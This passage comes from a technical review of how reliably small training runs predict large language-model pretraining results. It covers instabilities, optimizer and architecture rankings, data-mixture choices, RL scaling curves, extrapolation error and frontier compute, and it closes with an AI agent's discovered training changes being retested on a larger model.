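An apparent instability can come from the order of the training data. Near step 190,000, the training loss of Marin's model shifted and stayed at its new level, while its loss on separate test data did not change. The developers traced the shift to poor shuffling, which had grouped similar texts together. The shift disappeared when they changed the shuffling method and replaced some of the math data.

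### How much warning small runs give

Small runs can probably reveal most known failures. Both kinds of logit growth appear in small models at high learning rates, and the remedies that work there also work in large models, so developers can test a remedy on a small model before a large run. The problem with ε shows that researchers can also find a new failure by following internal trends, without waiting for a large run to break down.

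But researchers knew to look for the two logit failures because large models had already failed. Small runs at ordinary settings had often looked healthy, as with Moonlight before Kimi K2 and Marin's 8-billion-parameter model before its 32-billion-parameter one. Provoking a failure in a small model also requires unusual settings, such as the learning rate of 0.1 in Chen and colleagues' precision tests, which was about 700 times that of K2-Horizon's largest model. Such experiments can show how training fails and which remedy helps, but not the size at which an ordinary run will fail.

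Small runs are more reliable for testing remedies to known failures than for showing that a large run will be safe. Kimi K2's developers got a clear warning from a model with about a twentieth of the final number of parameters, because they trained it with the new optimizer and recorded its attention logits. Getting such a warning depends on recording the right quantity, and developers do not yet fully know which quantities to record. Even with full logs from six models, the K2-Horizon team did not identify why the 7-billion-parameter model was so much less stable than the 3.7-billion-parameter one.

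## Choosing between architectures, optimizers and data mixtures

A developer can rescale a learning rate when moving it from a small model to a large one, but can't rescale choices like where to put the normalization layers, which optimizer to use or which texts to train on. A small-scale result on one of these choices transfers if the option with the lower loss on the small model also has the lower loss on the large one, even if the gap between the options grows or shrinks.

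### Real and false reversals

In the earlier example of two designs whose curves cross at about 3.5 billion parameters, the eventual winner has a reducible loss 19% higher at 100 million. In general, if one design's reducible loss is r times the other's at size N₀, and its exponent is larger by Δ, the curves cross at

N = N₀ · r^(1/Δ)

This makes the crossing hard to locate from small runs. If the gap at 100 million parameters were still 19% but the exponent difference were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the crossing would move from 3.5 billion to about 720 billion parameters. Suppose a developer estimates both r and Δ from runs at 10 million and 100 million parameters, with a typical error of 1% in each measured reducible loss. The estimated crossing could easily fall between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

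Unequal tuning can make two designs appear to switch rank between small and large scale when they don't. In an invented example, design A's loss is 0.02 lower than design B's at both sizes when each is well tuned. The developer trains every model at one learning rate, which suits both small models and the large B but is four times too high for the large A. If a twofold error adds 0.01 to the loss and a fourfold error adds 0.04, the large A appears 0.02 worse than the large B.

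| | Small model | Large model, shared learning rate | Large model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 3.00 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Design B | 3.02 | 2.52 | 2.52 |

A developer who saw only the first two columns would conclude that the curves had crossed. Tuning both designs at the large size would correct the mistake, but small experiments are meant to avoid that tuning.

### Architectures whose ranking changes with size

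In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47), but a higher loss at the next size (2.04 against 2.02) and at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The loss of the Performer, which approximates attention using less compute, fell by only 0.07 between 0.22 and 0.74 billion parameters, half as much as the ordinary transformer's.

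Some of these comparisons depend on how size is measured. The smallest Evolved Transformer had 19 million parameters and the smallest ordinary transformer had 16 million, which might explain the Evolved Transformer's lead of 0.02. A variant with a more elaborate output layer had lower loss at every size, but its largest version needed about 75% more compute per pass than the largest ordinary transformer. Tay and colleagues also used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule for every architecture. The Performer's deficit is too large and consistent for this alone to explain, but the narrower reversals could partly reflect tuning.

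The ranking also depended on whether the architectures were compared by loss or by performance after fine-tuning. At about 220 million parameters, the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had a loss only 0.08 higher than the ordinary transformer's. After fine-tuning, it scored 76.3 on the GLUE language benchmark, while the ordinary transformer scored 83.8.

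### Normalization before or after the layer

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small, well-tuned models could settle an old architectural question. The original 2017 transformer normalized the running signal x after adding the output of a layer f (post-norm), while later models normalize the layer's input (pre-norm):

- post-norm: x_new = Norm(x + f(x))
- pre-norm: x_new = x + f(Norm(x))

Pre-norm appeared in 2018. In a 2019 study, it worked better than post-norm in most settings, but post-norm was better for translation with plentiful data. The field settled on pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

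The team trained 511 random post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, plus 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. It fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. The experiment took about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters, nearly all of it used for the 134-million-parameter runs.

Pre-norm had the lower loss over the tested range, and its law predicted the 134-million-parameter results very well. Post-norm's law was less accurate, probably because the search had not fully tuned the larger models. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout. As pre-norm models grew, their losses clustered in one peak near the best value, but many post-norm runs stayed in a second peak at higher loss.

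Beyond the tested range, whether pre-norm or post-norm was predicted to have the lower loss depended on an assumption about the loss floor. The fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually had the lower loss when each architecture had its own floor, but pre-norm remained better when both shared one.

Two hypothetical scaling laws show how the loss floor, the constant term in each law, affects where architectures change rank. Suppose pre-norm's loss is 1.70 + 20/N^0.2 and post-norm's is 1.68 + 22/N^0.2, where N is the number of parameters. Pre-norm leads by about 0.04 at 34 million parameters, but the curves cross at 10 billion, where 2/N^0.2 = 0.02. If post-norm's floor were 1.66, they would cross at about 300 million, and if it were 1.70, they would never cross. Floor estimates from small runs vary far too much to distinguish these cases.

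A shared loss floor is the more natural assumption because the floor is supposed to depend on the text, not the model. The curves can still cross if their exponents differ, but the result no longer depends on noise in separate floor estimates.

The team also checked that lower loss meant better performance. On several easy benchmarks, pre-norm and post-norm models with the same loss had about the same accuracy. The reasons to prefer pre-norm are therefore its lower loss, where there are data, and its easier tuning, which matters to anyone who can tune a large model only a little. Comparing pre-norm with post-norm is a less demanding test than a new question would be, because the researchers already knew the accepted answer.

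### How much faster than AdamW?

Muon is the best known of the newer matrix-based optimizers, which update each weight matrix as a whole. Others are SOAP, Shampoo and Kron. Papers introducing a new optimizer have often claimed that it reaches AdamW's loss with half the training.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these claims to badly tuned baselines. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimizer was also unfair. Lion and AdamW are fairly similar, but the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

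"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compares AdamW with ten alternatives. At 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, the researchers tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. For 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the settings whose best values changed with scale. They measured speedup by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss against training tokens and using it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss.

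No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers were the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would reach a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

Rankings also changed with training length. Muon was the best of the group at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160. The optimizers' loss curves could also cross more than once as the learning rate fell, so a comparison partway through training could pick the wrong optimizer.

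Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the shrinking advantage results from poor tuning. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used scaling rules to choose the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, training every model on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size.

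Their rule combines muP learning rates with a decay per step (the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient) that falls as 1/width. Under muP, AdamW's learning rate for hidden layers already falls as 1/width, so the coefficient can stay constant. Muon's learning rate for hidden layers stays constant because Muon fixes the size of each matrix update directly, so its coefficient must fall instead, for example from 0.1 to 0.025 when the model becomes four times as wide. Leaving the coefficient at 0.1 for both optimizers as width grows keeps AdamW well tuned but makes Muon steadily worse. Kosson and colleagues found it best to keep the decay per step constant across widths, but they trained every width on the same number of tokens.

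| Comparison with AdamW | How the larger models got their settings | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025: Muon | Tuned up to 520 million parameters, extrapolated to 1.2 billion | 1.4 falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues: Muon, SOAP, Shampoo | muP, with decay per step proportional to 1/width | About 1.4 up to 1.4 billion |
| Qiu and colleagues: Muon | Learning rate and decay per step both proportional to 1/width | Below 1.1 at 1.4 billion |

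The differences in loss between these results are very small. Qiu and colleagues point out that if loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute. At a loss of 3, a speedup of 1.4 then corresponds to a loss gap of about 0.050, and a speedup of 1.1 to a gap of 0.014. Mistuning that raised Muon's loss by 0.036 would therefore account for the entire decline in its speedup from 1.4 to 1.1.

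Wen and colleagues quite possibly mistuned Muon in their 2025 comparison at 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, they ran a full sweep at that size and found that their extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. For Muon, they assumed that only the learning rate needed adjusting with scale, even though the model's width tripled. But mistuning cannot be the whole explanation, since the speedup had already fallen to about 1.3 at sizes they tuned directly. The two teams also used different data and batch sizes.

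A follow-up supports the view that the advantage can survive. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a speedup of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. They then replaced weight decay with a method called Hyperball, which fixes the length R of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the length of each update u:

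W_new = R · Normalize(W − ηR · Normalize(u))

The learning rate η now sets the relative size of each update directly, instead of through a balance between growth and decay. With this change, Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and the advantage grew with longer training. The best learning rate also moved by a factor of only about 1.4 across widths and depths, which is one step in the sweep, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay.

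At 8 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. The 2025 law had predicted that a different version of Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW near this scale. The researchers chose both optimizers' hyperparameters by hand, so the result is encouraging but doesn't settle how the two would compare if both were well tuned.

### When tuning changes the trend as well as the gap

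Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of an optimizer's advantage remains after tuning at three model sizes. Xin compared Muon under constant weight decay with a version that weakens the decay as the learning rate falls. Losses are in bits per byte of text, and model sizes count only the parameters active for each token.

| Active parameters | Advantage at shared settings | Advantage after tuning both | Share that survives |
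|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The new method's advantage over constant weight decay appears to shrink with model size when both use the same settings, but to grow with size after tuning. The shared settings decayed the weights too strongly for both methods, which hurt constant decay more. The best amount of decay rose toward the shared value as models got larger, so the shared settings were less of a mismatch for larger models.

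The large drop in the advantage at the smallest size is convincing. A fuller search at that size, which also varied the learning rate, left an advantage of only 0.0026, and the new method won with all four random seeds. The evidence for the upward trend is much weaker, because each larger size was run with only one seed and the growth of 0.0015 is only about twice the typical variation between seeds. Some of the fitted optima also lay outside the range of settings tested.

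Extrapolating the settings would not have solved the problem. A law fitted to the two smaller sizes overshot the best decay at the largest by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which added 0.0014 to the loss of one method and 0.0020 to the other. These increases are a large fraction of the 0.0051 advantage being measured.

When the gap between two optimizers is larger than the possible gain from tuning a setting, that setting can safely stay untuned. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports a check of one such setting, the learning rate for the parameters that Muon leaves to AdamW. In models with 60 million parameters, the rate used gave a loss within 0.016 nats of the best, while Muon led AdamW by 0.03 to 0.20 nats, so tuning that rate further could not have reversed the ranking.

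The ranking of two well-tuned optimizers can depend on whether they are compared on equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on the two language models, because the optimizer's own calculations took more than half of the time in the standard Muon code. Earlier work cited by Wen and colleagues found that better code can reduce this overhead to under 10%, so AdamW's lead reflects the implementation more than Muon itself. Muon also lost more from poor tuning. With one randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall from the best available result was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

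### How often small models pick the right data

The data options are recipes that specify which sources to include, how strictly to filter them and how much repeated text to remove. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. They ranked the recipes by the 1-billion-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked how often results from smaller models correctly predicted the better of two recipes.

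Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two recipes would perform better at the target scale about 80% of the time. That is about 240 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 recipes, compared with 150 from guessing. Each small run takes only about 2% of the compute of a target run. The 80% figure counts every wrong choice equally, including those between recipes that perform almost the same.

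Fitting a scaling law to several model sizes should in principle work better than ranking recipes at one size, because a single-size ranking cannot show whether one recipe will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight such scaling-law methods, and none gave more accurate decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. They observed many cases where one recipe overtook another, but could not easily tell real changes in ranking from noise in the benchmark scores, so extrapolation probably added about as many mistakes as it prevented.

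Small models get hard questions wrong whatever their training data, so their accuracy hardly separates the recipes. The probability they give to the correct answer is more informative. With it, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of decisions between recipes on five benchmarks, including two coding tests, using 0.01% of the target model's compute, or roughly one run at 10 million parameters. Predictions on two math benchmarks remained close to chance.

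### Data recipes and the proxy's learning rate

*DataDecide* set the learning rate and batch size by model size, without tuning them for each recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to this common practice because a developer who adopts a recipe will then tune the large model's hyperparameters for it. They argue that the aim should be to find the recipe with the lowest loss after tuning.

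A small change in the learning rate could reverse a ranking of datasets even when model size stayed the same. In one experiment, researchers trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version with more of the repetitive text removed. The original gave better loss and benchmark scores at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the less repetitive version did better at the other, which was only slightly higher.

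A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the validation loss changes by about

−η · a + ½η² · c

where a measures how well the gradient from the training data lines up with the gradient from the validation data, and c is the curvature of the validation loss along the step. Suppose recipe A has a = 1.0 and c = 40, and recipe B has a = 0.9 and c = 10. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00098 and B by 0.00090. At η = 0.01, A lowers it by 0.0080 and B by 0.0085, so the ranking reverses. With a small enough learning rate, the curvature term becomes negligible and only the alignment matters.

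Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. They tested this on 23 data recipes that differed in source mix, filtering and removal of repeated text, and tuned the larger target models separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between recipe results on the small models and on the tuned target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three small models at rates below 0.0001. Using standard rates to choose a few recipes for full-scale testing could raise the target's final loss by more than 0.25.

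They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, in which the features are fixed at random and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. If the model is wider than some threshold and the learning rate is small enough, whichever of two datasets gives the lower validation loss would, with high probability, also give the lower loss at infinite width. This is because the steady effect of the data outweighs the random effect of individual batches when steps are small. Language models also learn their features, so the theorem makes the method plausible for them but doesn't guarantee that it works.

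The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem because the target models had the tuning that *DataDecide* left out. However, the targets had at most about 1 billion parameters, and most runs used 20 tokens per parameter. A very low learning rate also favors data that resemble the validation text early in training. It may miss a source that is useful at first but soon yields little further improvement.

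### Mixtures that change with the training budget

In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of adding more data diminishes at different rates for different sources. They worked out the best mixture of seven sources for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters at two budgets, 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion training tokens. Each mixture outperformed the other at the budget it was chosen for.

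Their explanation treats each source i as contributing a separate term to the loss:

L = Σ βᵢ · Nᵢ^(−γᵢ), with Σ Nᵢ = N

Here Nᵢ is the number of tokens from source i, βᵢ is the coefficient of its term, and γᵢ sets how quickly the source stops helping. In the best mixture, one more token from any source lowers the loss by the same amount, so βᵢγᵢ · Nᵢ^(−γᵢ−1) is equal for all of them. Sources with a larger γ therefore need fewer extra tokens as the budget grows.

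For example, suppose γ is 0.5 for an encyclopedia and 0.2 for general web text, and the best mixture at 0.3 billion tokens is an equal split between them. The number of encyclopedia tokens should then grow in proportion to the number of web tokens raised to the power 1.2/1.5, or 0.8.

| Total tokens | Encyclopedia | Web text | Encyclopedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.15 billion | 0.15 billion | 50% |
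| 2.4 billion | 0.95 billion | 1.5 billion | 39% |
| 21 billion | 6.0 billion | 15 billion | 28% |
| 188 billion | 38 billion | 150 billion | 20% |

From each row to the next, the encyclopedia's tokens grow 6.3-fold and the web tokens 10-fold. Kang and colleagues prove that, under this formula, multiplying each source's tokens by its constant factor always turns one best mixture into another. A developer can therefore find the best mixtures at two small budgets, calculate each source's factor from them, and multiply by the same factors repeatedly to reach a large budget. In their experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most at small budgets, while broad web text kept helping as training grew. The extrapolated mixtures reduced the GPT-2 model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) 28% faster than any alternative they tried.

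The direction of the shift is believable, but its size may not carry over to ordinary training. At 0.3 billion tokens, the model had trained on less than half a token per parameter, and even the longest runs, at 10 billion tokens, reached only about 13 tokens per parameter. The formula also leaves out model size, so it can't predict whether a larger model trained on the same number of tokens would need a different mixture.

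Loss is also less reliable for comparing data mixtures than for comparing architectures. Lourie and colleagues warn that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data. A mixture can lower the loss on one validation set without improving the abilities a developer wants.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. The outcome is usually a pass rate, the share of problems solved, which cannot rise above a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe its growth with compute C as an S-shaped curve:

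R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. A change in method that affects only B or C_mid makes learning faster or slower, but enough compute erases the difference, while a change in A remains.

Suppose two methods start at 30% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). The second has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint after 4,000.

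| GPU-hours | Faster method | Method with the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

The curves cross at 8,000 GPU-hours, so any shorter comparison of pass rates picks the method that ends up worse.

In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that performance ceilings differed between methods. They combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. The final performance closely matched a curve fitted to the early part of training. The starting model also matters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Khatri and colleagues' study, a large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter dense model with a sixth of the RL compute.

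The difficulty is estimating the ceiling before the curve begins to flatten. When C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B

Early results then determine only the ratio of A − R₀ to C_mid^B. With B = 1, a ceiling of 60% with a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours gives almost the same early curve as a ceiling of 70% with a midpoint of 1,333. After 100 GPU-hours, the pass rates are 32.7% and 32.8%.

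*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most RL runs stop before the flattening begins. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed results very well. For math problems and average scores, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit. They were less reliable for coding and planning. A developer with a short run can therefore predict the next stretch of training fairly well, but may be unable to tell which method has the higher ceiling.

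The ScaleRL prediction also extrapolated a run of one model, rather than extrapolating from a small model to a large one. To rely on a small model's ranking of RL methods, a developer would need evidence that the methods' performance ceilings keep the same order as the model grows.

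## How well whole maps have been predicted at larger scale

Most tests of transfer cover one part of a map, such as the best learning rate. Lourie and colleagues made the most direct test of a whole map. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to fit formulas that predict the loss of any reasonably good configuration, then compared the predictions with individual runs at 67, 134 and 268 million parameters.

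### Fitting one surface to several sizes

Most of the formulas multiply the reducible loss by a penalty that rises quadratically as the settings move away from the best configuration, in at most three directions. They differ in what can change with the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

- In the static version, the best configuration and the curvature are the same at every scale.
- In the moving-optimum version, the best position along each direction is z₀ + z_N log N + z_D log D. For settings on a log scale, this is a power law, like the fitted laws for the learning rate.
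- In the changing-curvature version, the best configuration stays fixed, but the curvature along direction i is λᵢ · N^νᵢ · D^ξᵢ.
- A fourth version lets both change.

The team also tried a quadratic without the three-direction limit and a small neural network that predicted the penalty from the settings and the scale. The table gives the mean squared errors. For the largest model, it also gives their square roots, which are typical errors in bits per character.

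| Version | Squared error, 67 million | Squared error, 268 million | Typical error, 268 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens only, ignoring settings | 0.0115 | 0.0198 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.0089 | 0.0155 | 0.12 |
| Changing curvature | 0.0054 | 0.0108 | 0.10 |
| Both changing | 0.0037 | 0.0101 | 0.10 |
| Static | 0.0048 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic without the limit | 0.0045 | 0.0088 | 0.09 |
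| Moving optimum | 0.0028 | 0.0066 | 0.08 |
| Scaling law, best configurations only | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

At 268 million parameters, the moving-optimum version reduced squared error by two-thirds compared with ignoring the settings. But its typical error of 0.08 bits per character is nearly as large as the 0.1 margin within which Lourie and colleagues counted configurations as close to the best. If the errors for two configurations were independent and normally distributed, the map would rank them correctly about 81% of the time when their true losses differed by 0.1, but only 57% of the time for a difference of 0.02. Similar configurations probably have similar errors, so the map may rank them better than this.

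The scaling law was far more accurate, but it predicted only the lowest loss at each combination of model size and training length. That is easier to predict because it varies less than the loss of a single run.

The test required the maps to extrapolate across settings as well as scale. The researchers fitted the maps to the best 7% to 12% of configurations in the small models, but tested them on the best 20% to 50% at 268 million parameters, depending on training length. Some of the error may therefore come from configurations unlike any in the fit. A test on the best tenth at every size would separate this error from error due to scale, but it would leave only about six configurations at the largest size.

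It is unclear which version is best. The version with both changes includes the moving-optimum version as a special case, and the team started fitting it from that case, yet it predicted the larger models less well than the moving optimum alone. Its extra flexibility probably led it to fit noise in the small models. The neural network did worst of the maps that used the settings, but in similar tests it could do best, depending on details such as its starting weights. Lourie and colleagues tried many other formulas without consistent success, and continued to tune each model size separately.

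### Why errors grow with distance

Suppose a developer measures the reducible loss at K model sizes and fits a straight line on log axes. Let uⱼ be the logarithm of size j, and yⱼ the logarithm of its reducible loss. The prediction at a larger size u\* is a weighted sum of the measurements, Σ hⱼyⱼ, with weights

hⱼ = 1/K + (u\* − ū)(uⱼ − ū)/S, where S = Σ(uₖ − ū)²

and ū is the average of the uⱼ. Statisticians call hⱼ the leverage of measurement j. It grows with the distance from ū to the target, and measurements at the ends of the fitted range have the most leverage.

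The table applies the formula to the four sizes that Lourie and colleagues used for fitting. The last column gives the prediction's typical error as a multiple of the error in one measurement, assuming the four measurement errors are independent and equally large.

| Target size | Weight of 4 million | 8 million | 17 million | 34 million | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
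| 268 million | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.1 trillion | −4.7 | −1.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

If the reducible loss at 34 million parameters is 1% too high, the prediction at 1.1 trillion is about 5% too high. Spacing the four sizes a factor of eight apart, from 4 million to 2.1 billion, would reduce the typical error at 1.1 trillion from 7.4 to 2.1, but a run at the largest fitted size would then take about 4,000 times as much compute. These figures assume that the developer knows the loss floor. In practice the floor is also fitted, and far from the data, error in the floor causes most of the error in the prediction.

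A whole map contains many such trends, because the best value and the curvature in each direction can have their own slopes. Predicting that a quantity will equal its average over the four sizes avoids the leverage problem. The typical error from noise is half that of one measurement at any target size, but the prediction misses any real trend.

The error from ignoring a trend and the error from estimating it badly both grow in proportion to the distance from ū, so the choice of whether to include the trend doesn't depend on how far away the target is. Including it helps on average only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. This could explain why the static map did so well. The best configuration may have moved enough to show a direction in the small models, while any change in curvature was too small or too noisy to estimate.

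### The distance to frontier runs

Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For the 268-million-parameter model, trained on 8.6 billion tokens, this comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The final stage, in which the learning rate decays, adds another quarter of that.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table compares it with some of the largest runs in the studies described so far.

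| Run | Operations | What the researchers tried at that scale | Grok 4's compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, 268 million parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 64 random configurations | 36 million |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.3 billion active parameters, 500 billion tokens | 3.9 × 10²¹ | Two ways of choosing the settings | 130,000 |
| Bjorck and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | A sweep of the learning rate | 120,000 |
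| Kim and colleagues, 17 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | One configuration | 490 |
| Kimi K2, 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | One configuration | 170 |

Zhou and colleagues' target runs used about 280 times the compute of the largest whole-map test, but compared only two recipes. The two largest runs each show that one configuration worked, but not how results would change at nearby settings.

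If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, a 36-million-fold gap in compute means a gap of about 6,000-fold in each. The 1.1-trillion-parameter target in the leverage example would be close to the frontier. At 32 tokens per parameter, training it would take 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, about half the estimate for Grok 4.

The gap will widen unless academic tests grow as fast as commercial training. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10²⁶ operations in training. Based on past trends, about 30 such models were expected by the start of 2027.

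A new model's final training run can be smaller than its predecessor's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### What laboratories disclose

With budgets this large, leading laboratories may well have tested maps much closer to frontier scale than any published study, but they reveal little about the results. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describes experiments as essential before a long pretraining run, because a developer wants to be sure that the algorithm is right before spending the compute. His account confirms the practice but doesn't cover which settings the laboratories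 vary, how large their test models are or how often a small-scale result fails at larger scale.

Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model's final training run took. For Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations from the model's benchmark scores and labeled the estimate low-precision. Because an estimate like this is based on the model's performance, it can't be used to judge whether the developer chose good settings.

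The publication Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Training settings that transferred badly from smaller runs could also explain the result, but nobody outside xAI has the data to tell these explanations apart.

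Developers of open models disclose more. Kim and colleagues published the five proxy runs they used to predict their learning rate, and the K2-Horizon team released complete training logs. A laboratory could show how well its maps work by publishing the predicted and actual loss of every held-out run, including the predictions that failed.

### Checking a map at an intermediate size

A developer can test a map before the final run by leaving one fairly large model size out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues chose between methods using models of 67 and 134 million parameters, and reserved models of 268 million parameters for the final test. Choosing and testing a method on the same size would make it look too accurate, because part of its advantage could be luck.

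At the held-out size, the developer trains the predicted best configuration, then halves and doubles one setting at a time. If the three losses for a setting are L₋, L₀ and L₊, a parabola through them has

- curvature: H = L₋ − 2L₀ + L₊
- best value: (L₋ − L₊)/(2H) doublings above the predicted one.

Suppose the losses are 2.520, 2.500 and 2.510. The curvature is 0.030, and the best value is 0.17 doublings, or about 12%, above the prediction. Using the predicted value instead of the best one raises the loss by only 0.0004, so the predicted location is good enough. But if the map had predicted a curvature of 0.015, it would have underestimated by half how much larger errors raise the loss.

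Random variation makes the curvature harder to check than the best value. If each loss in this example varied by 0.003 between seeds, the estimated curvature would typically be off by about 25% and the estimated best value by about 6%.

Seven settings would need 15 runs. If each run took 1% of the final run's compute, the whole check would take 15%. These runs don't test interactions between settings, but one more run can test a chosen pair. The developer doubles both settings and compares the change in loss with the sum of the changes from doubling each alone. The runs also provide internal measurements, such as attention logits, that may warn of instability.

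The held-out size should be far enough from the small models to make the test realistic. If the small runs use up to 10²¹ operations and the final run 10²⁵, a held-out run at 10²³ tests a hundredfold extrapolation. Even after adding that run to the fit, the developer must extrapolate another hundredfold and assume that the trend continues.

A check at a larger size can catch a setting that no longer fits. In one open training project, the developers tuned a batch size of 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with 1 million, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify. The run with the doubled batch took 2.76 hours, 5.2% less than an earlier run, and the developers then made the batch size change automatically with depth.

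### An AI agent's changes, retested on a larger model

AI agents can now run hundreds of small experiments, so retesting their discoveries on larger models matters more. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster.

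Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article about the experiment, reports that the agent had found them on a 12-layer model and that the improvements carried over to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some changes were numerical, such as new values for Adam's averaging rates and a new schedule for weight decay. Others corrected the design. One added a multiplier after QK-norm, without which attention had been spread over too many tokens.

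The retest is valuable because a search this large finds some improvements by luck. If 680 of the 700 changes had no real effect, and the agent accepted anything that beat the baseline by two standard deviations of the noise, it would accept about 15 useless changes. The agent chose the 20 changes without using results from the larger model, so the 11% gain there doesn't have this bias.

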